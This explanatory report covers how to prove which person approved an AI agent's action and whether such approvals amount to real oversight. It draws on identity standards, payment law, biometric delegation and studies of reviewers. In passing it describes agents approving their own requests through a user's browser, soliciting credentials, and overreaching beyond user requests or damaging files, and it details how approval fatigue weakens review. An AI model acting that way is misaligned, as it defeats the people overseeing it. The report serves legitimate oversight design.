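Suppose the laptop agent finds a better model and asks the officer to raise the task limit from 4,000 to 4,500 euros. The log shows an approval from account 417 at 16:10. The officer may have given it, but so may a colleague at an unlocked computer, a thief with a stolen session, or the agent itself, if it was operating the officer's browser. An enforcement point could not distinguish these cases, even if it checked every order to the cent.

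People who want proof of which person approved start from the wording of the AI Act, which requires deployers to assign oversight to natural persons with competence, training and authority. An account has none of these, so a company's record that account 417 approved doesn't show that a trained person did. With only that record, nobody outside the company could tell whether it followed the rule or just wrote an overseer's name on a form. Without proof of the person, one employee with two accounts could also satisfy the two-person rule for biometric matches.

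Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, makes a commercial version of the argument in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). Shikiar writes that agents can already buy and negotiate faster than a human could supervise them, but are held back because no merchant, bank or regulator can reliably distinguish a legitimate purchase from one made by a compromised agent. Shikiar proposes making every action traceable to a real person who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

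The argument goes too far as a reading of the AI Act. The Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, and its drafters could have required the same for other systems but didn't. The argument is much stronger as advice about evidence, because a deployer who has to defend an approval will want to know who gave it. It also applies better to approvals than to live supervision, since someone who watches an agent all afternoon and never needs to intervene gives no approval for a system to record.

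### Three facts behind one approval

To rely on the approval at 16:10, the company needs to know that account 417 belongs to a real, known person, that this person is the one using it now, and that they hold the purchasing role. Any of these can fail while the other two hold:

- A contractor registers under a false name and then signs in securely every day.
- The company checked the officer's passport on the first day, but the officer has left the computer unlocked.
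- The officer moved to marketing last week and still signs in under their own name.

Identity proofing establishes the first fact, and authentication establishes the second. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published as SP 800-63-4, grade the two on separate scales with three levels each. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* defines the identity assurance levels (IAL), and its *Authentication Assurance Levels* defines the authentication assurance levels (AAL).

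| Level | Identity proofing (IAL) | Authentication (AAL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One piece of evidence, plus details including a government identifier that the service checks against a credible source | One factor, such as a password. Sessions should last no more than 30 days |
| 2 | More or stronger evidence, such as two strong documents. The person can prove ownership with or without automated face matching | Two factors. Sessions should last no more than 24 hours, or one hour without activity |
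| 3 | The same evidence as level 2, but on site with a trained agent. The service keeps a biometric sample | A hardware-protected key that cannot leave its device, plus a second factor. Sessions last no more than 12 hours and should end after 15 minutes without activity |

The scales are independent, so an account can have the strongest login and no identity proofing. For the laptop order, the company's hiring checks can serve as proofing, as long as somebody links the account to the personnel file.

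At level 1, proofing can require as little as returning a code sent to a confirmed address. At level 3, NIST wants the biometric sample partly for non-repudiation, meaning evidence that holds up if the person later denies involvement. The sample could help show who enrolled for the account, but not who used it on a given occasion.

Authentication has a similar limit. Even level 3 gives "very high confidence that the claimant controls authenticators", so a colleague who has the officer's security key and knows its PIN would pass. Level 3 also requires "authentication intent", a deliberate act such as touching the key, which makes it harder for malware to log in unnoticed. The touch shows only that somebody meant to log in, not that they meant to buy laptops.

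Neither scale covers the third fact. The role has to come from the company's directory or from a credential that the company has signed.

### Fresh logins and separate devices

The simplest way to improve the evidence is to require a new login before a risky action. If the officer signed in at 09:00 and the session lasts 24 hours, that login is very weak evidence of who clicked at 16:10. The inactivity limit may not help, because a service could count an agent's clicks in the officer's browser as the officer's activity.

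In step-up authentication, the enforcement point refuses the request and specifies how strong and how recent the login must be. The officer signs in again, and the sign-in service issues a new token that records when and how. An OAuth extension defines the messages for this exchange, so a company doesn't have to invent them. But the new login shows only that the officer was there at about that time. If two agents are waiting for approval, it doesn't identify which request the officer meant to approve.

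Sending the request to the officer's phone can fix this, because the phone displays the supplier and the new limit, and software that has taken over the laptop can't alter that display. Both screens can also show a short matching code to help the officer tell this request from another one. NIST's post on agent identity describes a known weakness of phone approvals. Attackers who already have a password send one login request after another until the victim gives in and approves, and the phone correctly reports that the right person pressed the button.

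### Hardware keys and FIDO's work on agents

Another problem with typed one-time codes is that a person can give them to an agent. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation function lets an agent ask its user for more information, and NIST warns that an agent could use it to ask for credentials. If an officer pastes a code into the chat, the agent can log in as the officer.

FIDO sign-in, the technology behind passkeys and many security keys, removes this possibility. The device creates a separate pair of keys for each website. It gives the website the public key and keeps the private one, so the officer has no secret to read out, type or paste. At login, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it together with the website's address. A fake website gets a signature for the wrong address, which the real website will reject.

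A passkey proves nothing about what the person intended, as White (2026) argues in *Authentication does not equal authorization*. Many passkeys also synchronise between a person's devices. This is convenient, but it requires a private key that can leave the device, so NIST excludes synchronised passkeys from level 3.

Agents may weaken the proof further. When the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced its work on agents in April, board member Dashlane, a password manager, said it had been building towards secure passkey use by agents. If agents can use passkeys, a successful passkey login is no longer good evidence of a person at the keyboard, and the service would need some other sign that a human took part.

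FIDO's new working group, chaired at launch by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, aims to draw clear boundaries between what a user does and what an agent does. According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, agents should be able to sign in for users without holding their raw credentials, and users should be able to audit and revoke that access. A separate payments group is working from Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework, which creates a shared record of what the user authorised. In August, NIST said work on agent authenticators tied to user identities was still in its early phases.

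Vendors haven't waited for the standards. Burt (2026) reported in October, in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, that one company, Token, has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents and another, Proof, is advancing signed authorization.

### Credentials that state a role

Inside the company, the enforcement point can look up the officer's role in the staff directory. The supplier can't, and it may want to know that the person behind a 4,500-euro order had the authority to place it. A verifiable credential that states the officer's role gives the supplier a way to check:

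1. The company signs a statement that the holder of a certain key is a purchasing officer with a limit of 5,000 euros per order, valid until 31 December.
2. The officer keeps the statement in a digital wallet and uses the matching private key to sign the order.
3. The supplier checks the company's signature on the statement and the officer's signature on the order.
4. The supplier checks that the company hasn't revoked the statement.

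The last step matters because the officer might have changed jobs yesterday. If the supplier asked the company about each credential, the company would learn every place the officer used it. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a vendor's response to NIST, recommends published status lists instead. Each credential has a position in a list, and the supplier downloads the whole list and checks that position. The list can be out of date between the company's updates, whereas a directory lookup would be current.

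SpruceID would trace an agent's authority back to a "legal person", which it defines as an organisation or a human. A chain could therefore end at "Acme GmbH", which, like account 417, doesn't identify the person who approved. SpruceID would also let an agent approve another agent's request for more authority, if a human had authorised it to. Both choices are practical, but neither satisfies people who want a natural person behind each approval.

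European governments may provide the foundation for proving which consumer approved an action. EU law requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and WE BUILD, a European wallet project, see these wallets as a basis for trust in agents. A government wallet can establish who a person is, but an employer would still have to add the person's role.

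### Binding a face to an agent's task

*Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (Benjamin, Jain and Nandakumar, 2026) presents a design called BIND, which is attractive because users can't lend their face to someone else as they could a key. BIND combines a fresh scan of the user's face with the agent's identifier and the scope of its task. Only someone with a sufficiently similar face scan can separate them again.

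The difficulty is that two scans of one face are never identical, while cryptography normally needs exact matches. BIND uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can repair damage. Let c be the encoded agent identifier and scope, and b′ the fresh scan, turned into a string of bits of the same length. The user's device computes

S = b′ ⊕ c

where ⊕ puts a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 wherever they agree. S looks like noise, and the agent carries it as the core of its delegation token. When the agent wants to act, an identity service takes the scan b that it stored when the user enrolled and computes

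b ⊕ S = c ⊕ (b ⊕ b′)

The result is c with an error at every position where the two scans differ. If the differences are few enough, the code corrects the errors and recovers c.

For example, if the message is 10 and the code repeats each bit three times, c is 111000. If the fresh scan is 101101, S is 010101. The stored scan of the same person is 100101, which differs from the fresh scan in one place. Combining the stored scan with S gives 110000, and taking the majority in each group of three bits recovers 10. A stranger's scan of 010010 would give 000111, which decodes to 01. The service would reject the stranger because the hash of this result doesn't match the one in the token.

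The real system encrypts the identifier and scope before encoding them and uses messages of 1,024 bits or more. Benjamin and colleagues tested it on three standard collections of face photographs with three face-recognition models. The model behind their headline result performed as follows at the same settings:

| Photographs | Right person accepted, 1,024 bits | Wrong person accepted, 1,024 bits | Right person accepted, 4,096 bits |
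|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal views | 96.00% | 0.00% | 84.80% |
| Varied pose and lighting | 93.27% | 0.12% | 84.29% |
| Controlled changes of pose, expression and lighting | 89.16% | 0.00% | 75.50% |

An officer who approved 20 requests a day would fail about once a day at the best of these rates and about twice a day at 89%. Longer messages, which leave room for more detailed limits, made failures more common. A different setting accepted the right person slightly more often on the frontal photographs, at 96.4%, but it accepted the wrong person 7.8% of the time, which is too often for it to serve as evidence. The zero in the top row is uncertain because the percentages for that collection move in steps of 0.2, which suggests about 500 comparisons, too few to rule out a true rate of half a percent.

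The threat model covers an attacker who alters a token in transit, invents a user or agent, or uses a genuine token for a different agent or user. As a worst case, Benjamin and colleagues assume the attacker has stolen one secret, the key that scrambles each user's face data. They leave a rigorous security analysis for later. The experiments measured how well photographs matched, so they don't show how the system would handle a mask or a deepfake in front of the camera.

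The most serious weakness seems to be that the identity service stores enrolled face data unprotected, although the paper notes that other techniques could protect it. The other inputs to a delegation token are public keys and the task itself, so a thief who copied the database could apparently create valid tokens in any user's name. A dishonest employee of the service could do the same, so a token would be poor proof against a user who denied approving a task. A service that uses FIDO keys stores only public keys, which a thief can't use to sign anything. NIST doesn't accept a biometric as an authenticator on its own, and it prefers that faces or fingerprints be compared on a local device rather than centrally.

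BIND also captures the user's face when they delegate the task, but the agent may present the token hours later, when nobody is there. Agents created during the task would have to return to the user for their own tokens. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring this only for critical tasks.

### Payment codes as a precedent

European payment law already requires something close to proof of approval for each action, and banks have years of experience with it. The European Banking Authority (EBA) explains that the EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication when a payer initiates an electronic payment, using at least two of three elements, which are something the payer knows, something they have and something they are. For remote payments, the authentication must also link the transaction to a specific amount and payee, which is called dynamic linking.

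The directive left the details to technical standards. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* sets four conditions for the link. The payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must match what the payer agreed to, and any change to the amount or payee must invalidate it. Payment providers must also protect the information on the payer's screen, because the code offers no protection if malware has changed the amount displayed.

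OneSpan's *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*, a vendor's guide, describes one way to do this on a phone. The bank sends a notification, and its app shows the payment. The payer confirms with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone calculates a code over the payment data. In simplified form,

code = f(k, amount, payee, n)

where k is a secret key on the phone, n is a number that the bank uses only once, and f is a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. As with the transaction hashes used for agents, any change to the amount gives a different code and the payment fails.

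The regulation requires a batch code to be specific to the total and to the specified payees. One questioner told the EBA that the market was worried about how to link a code to a batch file with thousands of account numbers, and another said it was impractical to make a payer aware of every payee in such a batch. In the EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, a third asked whether part of the payee's identifier would be enough. Article 14 of the AI Act will raise similar questions but offers less guidance for answering them, because its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system is much harder to turn into a code than an amount and an account number.

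Payment providers also have to report their fraud figures, which regulators publish. According to the EBA (2025), fraud in the European Economic Area (EEA) stayed at about 0.002% of the value of transactions in 2024, but the total rose from 3.5 to 4.2 billion euros. Payments with strong authentication generally had less fraud, especially card payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require strong authentication. Those payments probably differ in other ways too, so authentication may not explain the whole gap. This evidence is still far better than any available on approvals of agents' actions.

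The benefit was less clear for credit transfers, where the payer sends money directly to another account. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) reports that authenticated transfers can have higher fraud rates, probably because banks apply strong authentication more consistently to risky or valuable payments. The higher rates therefore don't show that authentication increases fraud.

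Authentication does not stop fraud in which a criminal persuades the victim to send the money, because the victim authenticates correctly. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that this manipulation of the payer was the dominant type of credit-transfer fraud in nearly all reporting countries. Losses from credit-transfer fraud reached 2.2 billion euros in 2024, and the EBA found that users bore about 85% of them, mainly because of such scams.

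More recent reports from Ireland show a similar pattern. Losses from fraudulent payments rose by more than a quarter to 180 million euros in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). In December, The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026) reported that more than 10% of the population said they had been victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019.

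With an agent involved, a deceiver can target the agent as well as the officer. A fake supplier could convince the laptop agent, which would then ask the officer to approve a payment of 1,900 euros to a plausible company. The officer would see the correct amount and payee, and approve. Every check would pass, even if the officer had not thought about the request.

The precedent also fits unattended agents poorly. A payment code needs an amount and a payee, and neither is known yet when the officer sends the agent to look for laptops. The officer can sign limits in advance, as the Agent Payments Protocol allows, but the signature then proves only who set the limits, not who approved the order.

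### What the proof costs in privacy and access

A system that can prove who approved every action also holds a record of what each person did and when. If the officer presents the same identifier to forty suppliers, the suppliers can combine their records. SpruceID recommends pairwise identifiers, which give each supplier a different identifier for the same officer. It also recommends selective disclosure, so the officer could prove a purchasing role without giving a name.

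Both measures help, but neither makes the officer untraceable. Common forms of selective disclosure reveal the issuer's signature, so two suppliers who see the same signature know they are dealing with the same person. The issuer can prevent this by supplying a batch of single-use credentials, but that takes more administration. The order itself may also identify the officer, since a small company often has only one purchasing officer and one delivery address.

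The theft of biometric data has more lasting consequences than the theft of a key, because the company can replace a key in a day but the officer's face stays the same. BIND's scrambling step lets a service cancel one stored version and create another from the same face, but this protects the officer only as long as nobody obtains the original image. NIST's highest proofing level, which provides the strongest evidence of identity, also creates the most sensitive database because it requires the service to keep a biometric sample.

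Proofing also excludes people. Even at the lowest level, NIST requires a piece of identity evidence and at least one government identifier, so someone with no documents may not get through the ordinary process, though the guidelines provide for trained referees who can handle exceptions. For people with limited access to technology, level 2 allows a code by post, but this requires a confirmed physical address, and NIST notes that relatives and close associates can intercept the code. The highest level requires attending a site, which is hard for people who live far away or can't easily travel. Employers have usually checked their staff's documents already, so the burden falls mostly on members of the public. If a bank demanded high-level proofing before an applicant could contest a refusal, it would shut out some of the people its officers had refused, even though the measure was meant to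 hold those officers to account.

Approval logs create a direct conflict between auditing and data protection. An auditor reviewing an order a year later wants to know who approved it, from which device and after what kind of login. But data protection law requires the company to collect no more personal data than it needs and to delete it when it is no longer needed. A complete log of approvals would also be a detailed record of the officer's working day. Where no law sets a retention period, NIST requires the organisation that checks logins to assess the privacy and security risks, decide how long to keep its records, and inform users. That procedure is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how long the retention period should be.

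One reply is to log a pseudonym that can be linked to a person only under set conditions. The supplier's log might record "buyer 8812", while a separate office holds the list that connects 8812 to the officer and opens it only for a court order or a formal investigation. Benjamin and colleagues split their logs in a similar way. The identity service records the user beside a hash, and the token service records the agent and the scope. An investigator needs both logs to learn who authorised what. Group signatures, a cryptographic technique, also let any member of a group sign anonymously while a designated opener can identify the signer.

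These designs reduce routine exposure, but someone can always identify the person behind a pseudonym. The cryptography can require two officials to act together to reveal a name, but it can't ensure that they have a good reason, and a court or government can later widen the conditions for disclosure. Anyone who steals the list linking pseudonyms to names can bypass these controls. For the laptop purchase, this seems an acceptable trade-off because the company needs the officer's name and the supplier rarely does.

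### Staff and customers

Most of these mechanisms work much better inside a company. The employer knows its staff, can give each of them a security key in person, and can forbid passkeys that sync to a home computer. It can require agents to have their own accounts, and it knows when someone's role changes because it made the change. If the employer enforces all this, it can have good evidence of who approved the 4,500 euros.

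An online shop has none of these advantages. NIST points out that businesses have little or no control over the agents their customers use, and may struggle to tell an agent from a human when the customer has shared a password. A shop that required every customer to prove their identity would lose many of them, and still wouldn't know who or what was using the account after login. Asking for a fingerprint on the customer's phone would help with expensive orders, but it would annoy people who use an agent because they don't want to be asked.

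Banks have to identify their customers and apply strong authentication, so a shop can rely on them for proof that a known customer approved a payment. But an agent can do a lot of harm without paying for anything. If it changes the delivery address, cancels an order or closes the account, no bank is involved, and the shop's only evidence of who approved the change is the login.

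## The case that a named approver is not oversight

Suppose a bank's scoring system recommends refusing a loan, and at 14:32 a clerk signs in with a hardware key and presses "confirm". The record shows that the clerk was present, held the right role and confirmed this specific refusal. Sceptics can accept all of this and still deny that anyone oversaw the system. The law requires a person who understood the recommendation and could have decided otherwise, and the record does not show that the clerk met either condition.

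The sceptics have three main arguments. People can't control agents in the way the AI Act assumes. Controls on delegation protect whoever delegated, who is often not the person at risk. And a human approver can make a bad system look acceptable. The second argument is probably the strongest, because better technology does little to solve the problem it raises.

### Whether people can control agents as Article 14 assumes

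*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the abilities listed in Article 14(4) assume a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents. For example, someone must specify in advance which events trigger an automatic kill switch, but an agent in unfamiliar situations will often meet events that nobody listed. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist. Providers also need detailed knowledge of the underlying language model to help overseers interpret what the agent does, and the paper finds the Act's disclosure duties for model companies too general to provide this.

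The paper is just as critical of what the Act requires of deployers. It questions whether their general duty to follow the provider's instructions includes setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and it interprets their duty to monitor as little more than passive observation. That leaves one explicit oversight duty, to assign a competent overseer. A company could try to meet it by putting a name on a list, and good identity controls would record that name accurately even if the person did no overseeing.

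This reading seems slightly too weak, because it leaves out the "necessary support" that deployers owe their overseers. Article 26 also lets deployers decide how to organise their resources for implementing the provider's oversight measures, which would be odd if they could ignore those measures. Still, the Act doesn't specify how much a deployer must do, and no court will have reason to decide before December 2027.

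The argument about control is strongest for agents that act fast and irreversibly without asking. It is weaker for the laptop agent, because the company can hold unusual orders until someone releases them, so there is nothing to undo. It hardly applies to the loan, where the system produces a score and waits. A person at a stop button also has an advantage over an automatic switch, because they can respond to a problem they didn't foresee, as long as they notice it.

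Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice defects in a coding agent's work in *Looks Fine to Me*. They gave 36 participants programming tasks to complete with an agent that sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes delivered defective code that still passed the automatic checks, and sometimes delivered code that visibly failed them. The researchers tracked the participants' gaze, heart activity, cursor movements and keystrokes.

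Participants readily found the fault when a check failed, but they often missed silent defects and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some had the evidence and misread it. In interviews before the experiment, one regular user described staying active in a long exchange with an agent while contributing little more than "yes", "no" and "fix this".

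Many of these participants could have looked diligent in a log of clicks and minutes on screen. The study is small and covers only programming, so it can't show how often overseers in other fields would miss a fault. It does suggest that the power to stop a system is most useful when the system gives a visible sign of trouble, and providers can do more than overseers to make trouble visible.

### A refused loan with a valid signature

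Suppose the applicant refused at 14:32 scored 41 against the bank's threshold of 50 because of a short credit history. The file also contains payslips and a new permanent contract, which the scoring system doesn't use. The clerk has authority to approve the loan, but has forty refusals to sign off before a meeting, so the clerk looks at the score for half a minute and confirms the refusal.

The bank can use its record to rule out an impostor, show that nobody altered the file, and find the clerk if something goes wrong. But the record does very little for the applicant, because nobody has read the payslips.

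In the laptop example, the officer who bears much of the risk also holds the controls. The loan applicant delegated no authority, so has none to limit or revoke. The clerk's authority comes from the bank, which also holds all the controls on it.

*Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) finds two reasons in European data protection law for putting a human into automated decisions: to let people contest decisions about them, and to keep organisations in control of their own decisions and answerable for them. The clerk's signature partly serves the second purpose but hardly serves the first. Lazcoz and de Hert add that the person affected does not see a reviewer who acts before the decision, and has no right to learn about or contact that reviewer.

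An empty approval can leave the applicant worse off. If the bank persuades a court that its clerk took a real part in the decision, the decision doesn't count as solely automated, and the applicant loses the GDPR's route to a review. Strong proof of the clerk's identity, role and presence would help the bank make that case. The EU guidelines on token gestures and the SCHUFA judgment make it harder, and the GDPR requires the bank to demonstrate that it complied. But an applicant who doesn't know how the clerk worked has little reason to complain.

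Authorities do enforce the right where it applies. Lazcoz and de Hert report that Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021, partly because the platform lacked the required safeguards for automated decisions about its riders. According to *Better together*, the EU's Court of Justice has also linked the fairness of automated decisions to human intervention, both in SCHUFA and in a case on air passenger records. That link holds only if the human makes some difference to the outcome.

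### Experiments on people who review recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers make that difference. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of system to predict performance. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and the "fair" kind left them out.

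Each professional then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. Some had no AI, some had the fair system and some had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the advice. Professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women, but with the generic system, which strongly favoured men, they discriminated against women. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

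The professionals often overrode the system. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main tendency as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice. The professionals overrode the system partly to suit their own preferences, and still let its discrimination through. A bank may therefore have a problem even if its clerks often depart from the score, though it almost certainly has one if they never do.

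In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, the professionals said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the research that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

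The experiment was a game with small payments, and nobody's career depended on it. A clerk who knows that an auditor can identify every signature might take more care, which would support identity controls, but the study didn't test this. Artificial tasks are a general weakness in this field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most of the empirical work uses controlled checking exercises and indirect measures of oversight.

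Other experiments have found the opposite tendency, automation bias. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients did worse when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily read explanation. This is a problem for Article 14, because explanations are the obvious way to help an overseer interpret an output correctly.

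Real workplaces add pressures that these experiments leave out. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they were overworked and undertrained, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Even a perfect access-control system would have recorded that every adviser was allowed to override the algorithm, when in practice some could not.

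Some evidence suggests that human reviewers can help. The German research institute HIIG, in a case study of credit lending, calls human judgment indispensable there, particularly in ambiguous cases. Staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its screening algorithm's errors. People seem most useful when they have relevant information that the system lacks, such as the payslips in the loan file. The clerk could have contributed to the decision, but the bank had arranged the work so that the clerk didn't.

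### Approval as cover for a bad system

The Allegheny example comes from *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021), whose overall conclusion is much less favourable. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that most research gives little reason to expect any of these approaches to work, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

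The results of these examples vary, as they did in the Commission's study. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, usually to detain them. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

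Green's larger worry is that people who believe a human will catch the mistakes will accept an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, and that the agency and its supplier can then blame the human when mistakes get through. Two US state supreme courts, in Indiana and Wisconsin, reasoned in roughly this way. They allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because the judges kept their discretion over how to use them.

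The EDPS similarly warns that human oversight should complement sound design and can't make up for its absence, and that organisations may test too little if they expect operators to catch errors. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable cancer treatments in several cases. The suppliers expected oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

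Identity controls could make this problem worse. Someone who sees an initial on a paper form may wonder whether anyone read the form. A cryptographic signature tied to a verified employee looks like much better evidence of review, although it is no better at showing that the employee read what they signed.

Green's argument fits laws such as the GDPR better than it fits the AI Act. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions stop applying once a human takes a real part, while the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data and accuracy apply however good the overseer is. Green also defines human oversight as judgment at the moment of a particular decision, so the criticism doesn't apply to people who set an agent's limits beforehand. The evidence that human review often fails is much stronger than the evidence that requiring it spreads bad systems, because nobody knows how many agencies would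 have rejected an algorithm if they hadn't been able to point to a human reviewer.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Software now records millions of human approvals of agents' actions, which provide a new kind of evidence. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

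The approval rates that sceptics like to quote show very little on their own. If one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of all commands. A reviewer who refuses 3% of commands at random approves 97%, but catches only about 3% of the dangerous ones. Someone has to know which commands were dangerous to tell the two reviewers apart.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The rate was about 17% for commands shown early in a session and about 5% for those shown after fifty or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

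That is strong evidence that people stop reading. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and some may have assumed that a test environment couldn't cause real damage. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, because it published the figures to support making auto mode the default. But the gap is very large, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious.

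People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action separately blocked roughly 60% of the seven, judging from the paper's figures. They saw only 18 prompts, which described actions such as spending or deleting, and more than a third of the prompts deserved a refusal, whereas Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command in a long run of harmless ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they show that human approval has no single success rate.

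Unclear prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits any code in the script. These reports can't show how many accidents approval prevented, but they do show that some users lacked the information they needed to decide whether to refuse.

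High approval rates can also coexist with other forms of supervision. In February, Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent approve more of its own steps but also interrupted it more often. Some had apparently moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, while others had probably just grown tired. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

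NIST compares agents' permission prompts with the floods of login requests that attackers send to people's phones. When an agent asks too often, users learn to click "allow" to keep the work going, and the click becomes much weaker proof that they accepted the action. Agents present the harder problem. Users can simply refuse any login request they didn't start, because such a request is always suspicious. But nearly all of an agent's requests deserve approval, so users who click without reading are right almost every time.

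### Four hundred requests a day

Suppose a company's agents send one reviewer 400 requests for approval in a day, of which four are harmful. The reviewer could spend 20 seconds on each request, or software could select 20 for a careful five-minute review each and let the other 380 through after automatic checks. Suppose also that the selection includes three of the four harmful requests, and that the reviewer catches half of the harmful requests they see in a quick review and 90% in a careful one.

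| | Review everything | Review a selection |
|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 400 | 20 |
| Time for each | 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time | 133 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Harmful requests the reviewer sees | 4 | 3 |
| Share of those caught | 50% | 90% |
| Harmful requests that pass | 2 | 1.3 |

The number that pass, on average, is

passed = H × (1 − s × c)

where H is the number of harmful requests, s is the share of them that reach the reviewer, and c is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Reviewing everything makes s equal to 1, but c is low. Reviewing a selection raises c, and the result then depends on s.

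The answer depends on these inputs, all of which are assumptions. If the selection picks up only two of the four harmful requests, 2.2 pass, and the company would have done better to review everything. If the quick reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, about 3.5 pass when everything is reviewed. Selective review would then be slightly better even if it picked up only one of the four, because 3.1 would pass.

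The calculation also treats all harm as equal. The request the software fails to select gets no human attention, and it could be the worst of the four. A company should therefore choose some requests for human review by how much damage they could do, even if the software rates them safe, and add a few at random to find out what the selection is missing.

### Ways to improve review

Supporters of approval can reply that the evidence is against bad review, and that companies know how to do better. The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often and at the right points, for example by using the risk tiers that supporters of per-action checks propose. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, since deleting a file that has a backup is different from deleting the only copy.

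But reducing the number of prompts is not enough alone. One group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they also blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than approving every action separately. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the difficult decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that took place in this group, a human had approved 133. A company that wants fewer prompts to lead to better review therefore has to decide some cases in advance and give reviewers more time and information for the rest.

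Another remedy is to approve a whole plan. NIST mentions "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent starts. Users seem to review plans more carefully, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its individual requests. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since people may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, an officer can judge a plan to buy two laptops from a named supplier for 3,600 euros, but not the 60th request to open a web page. The approval covers only the plan, so software has to compare the agent's later actions with the plan and stop the agent when they differ.

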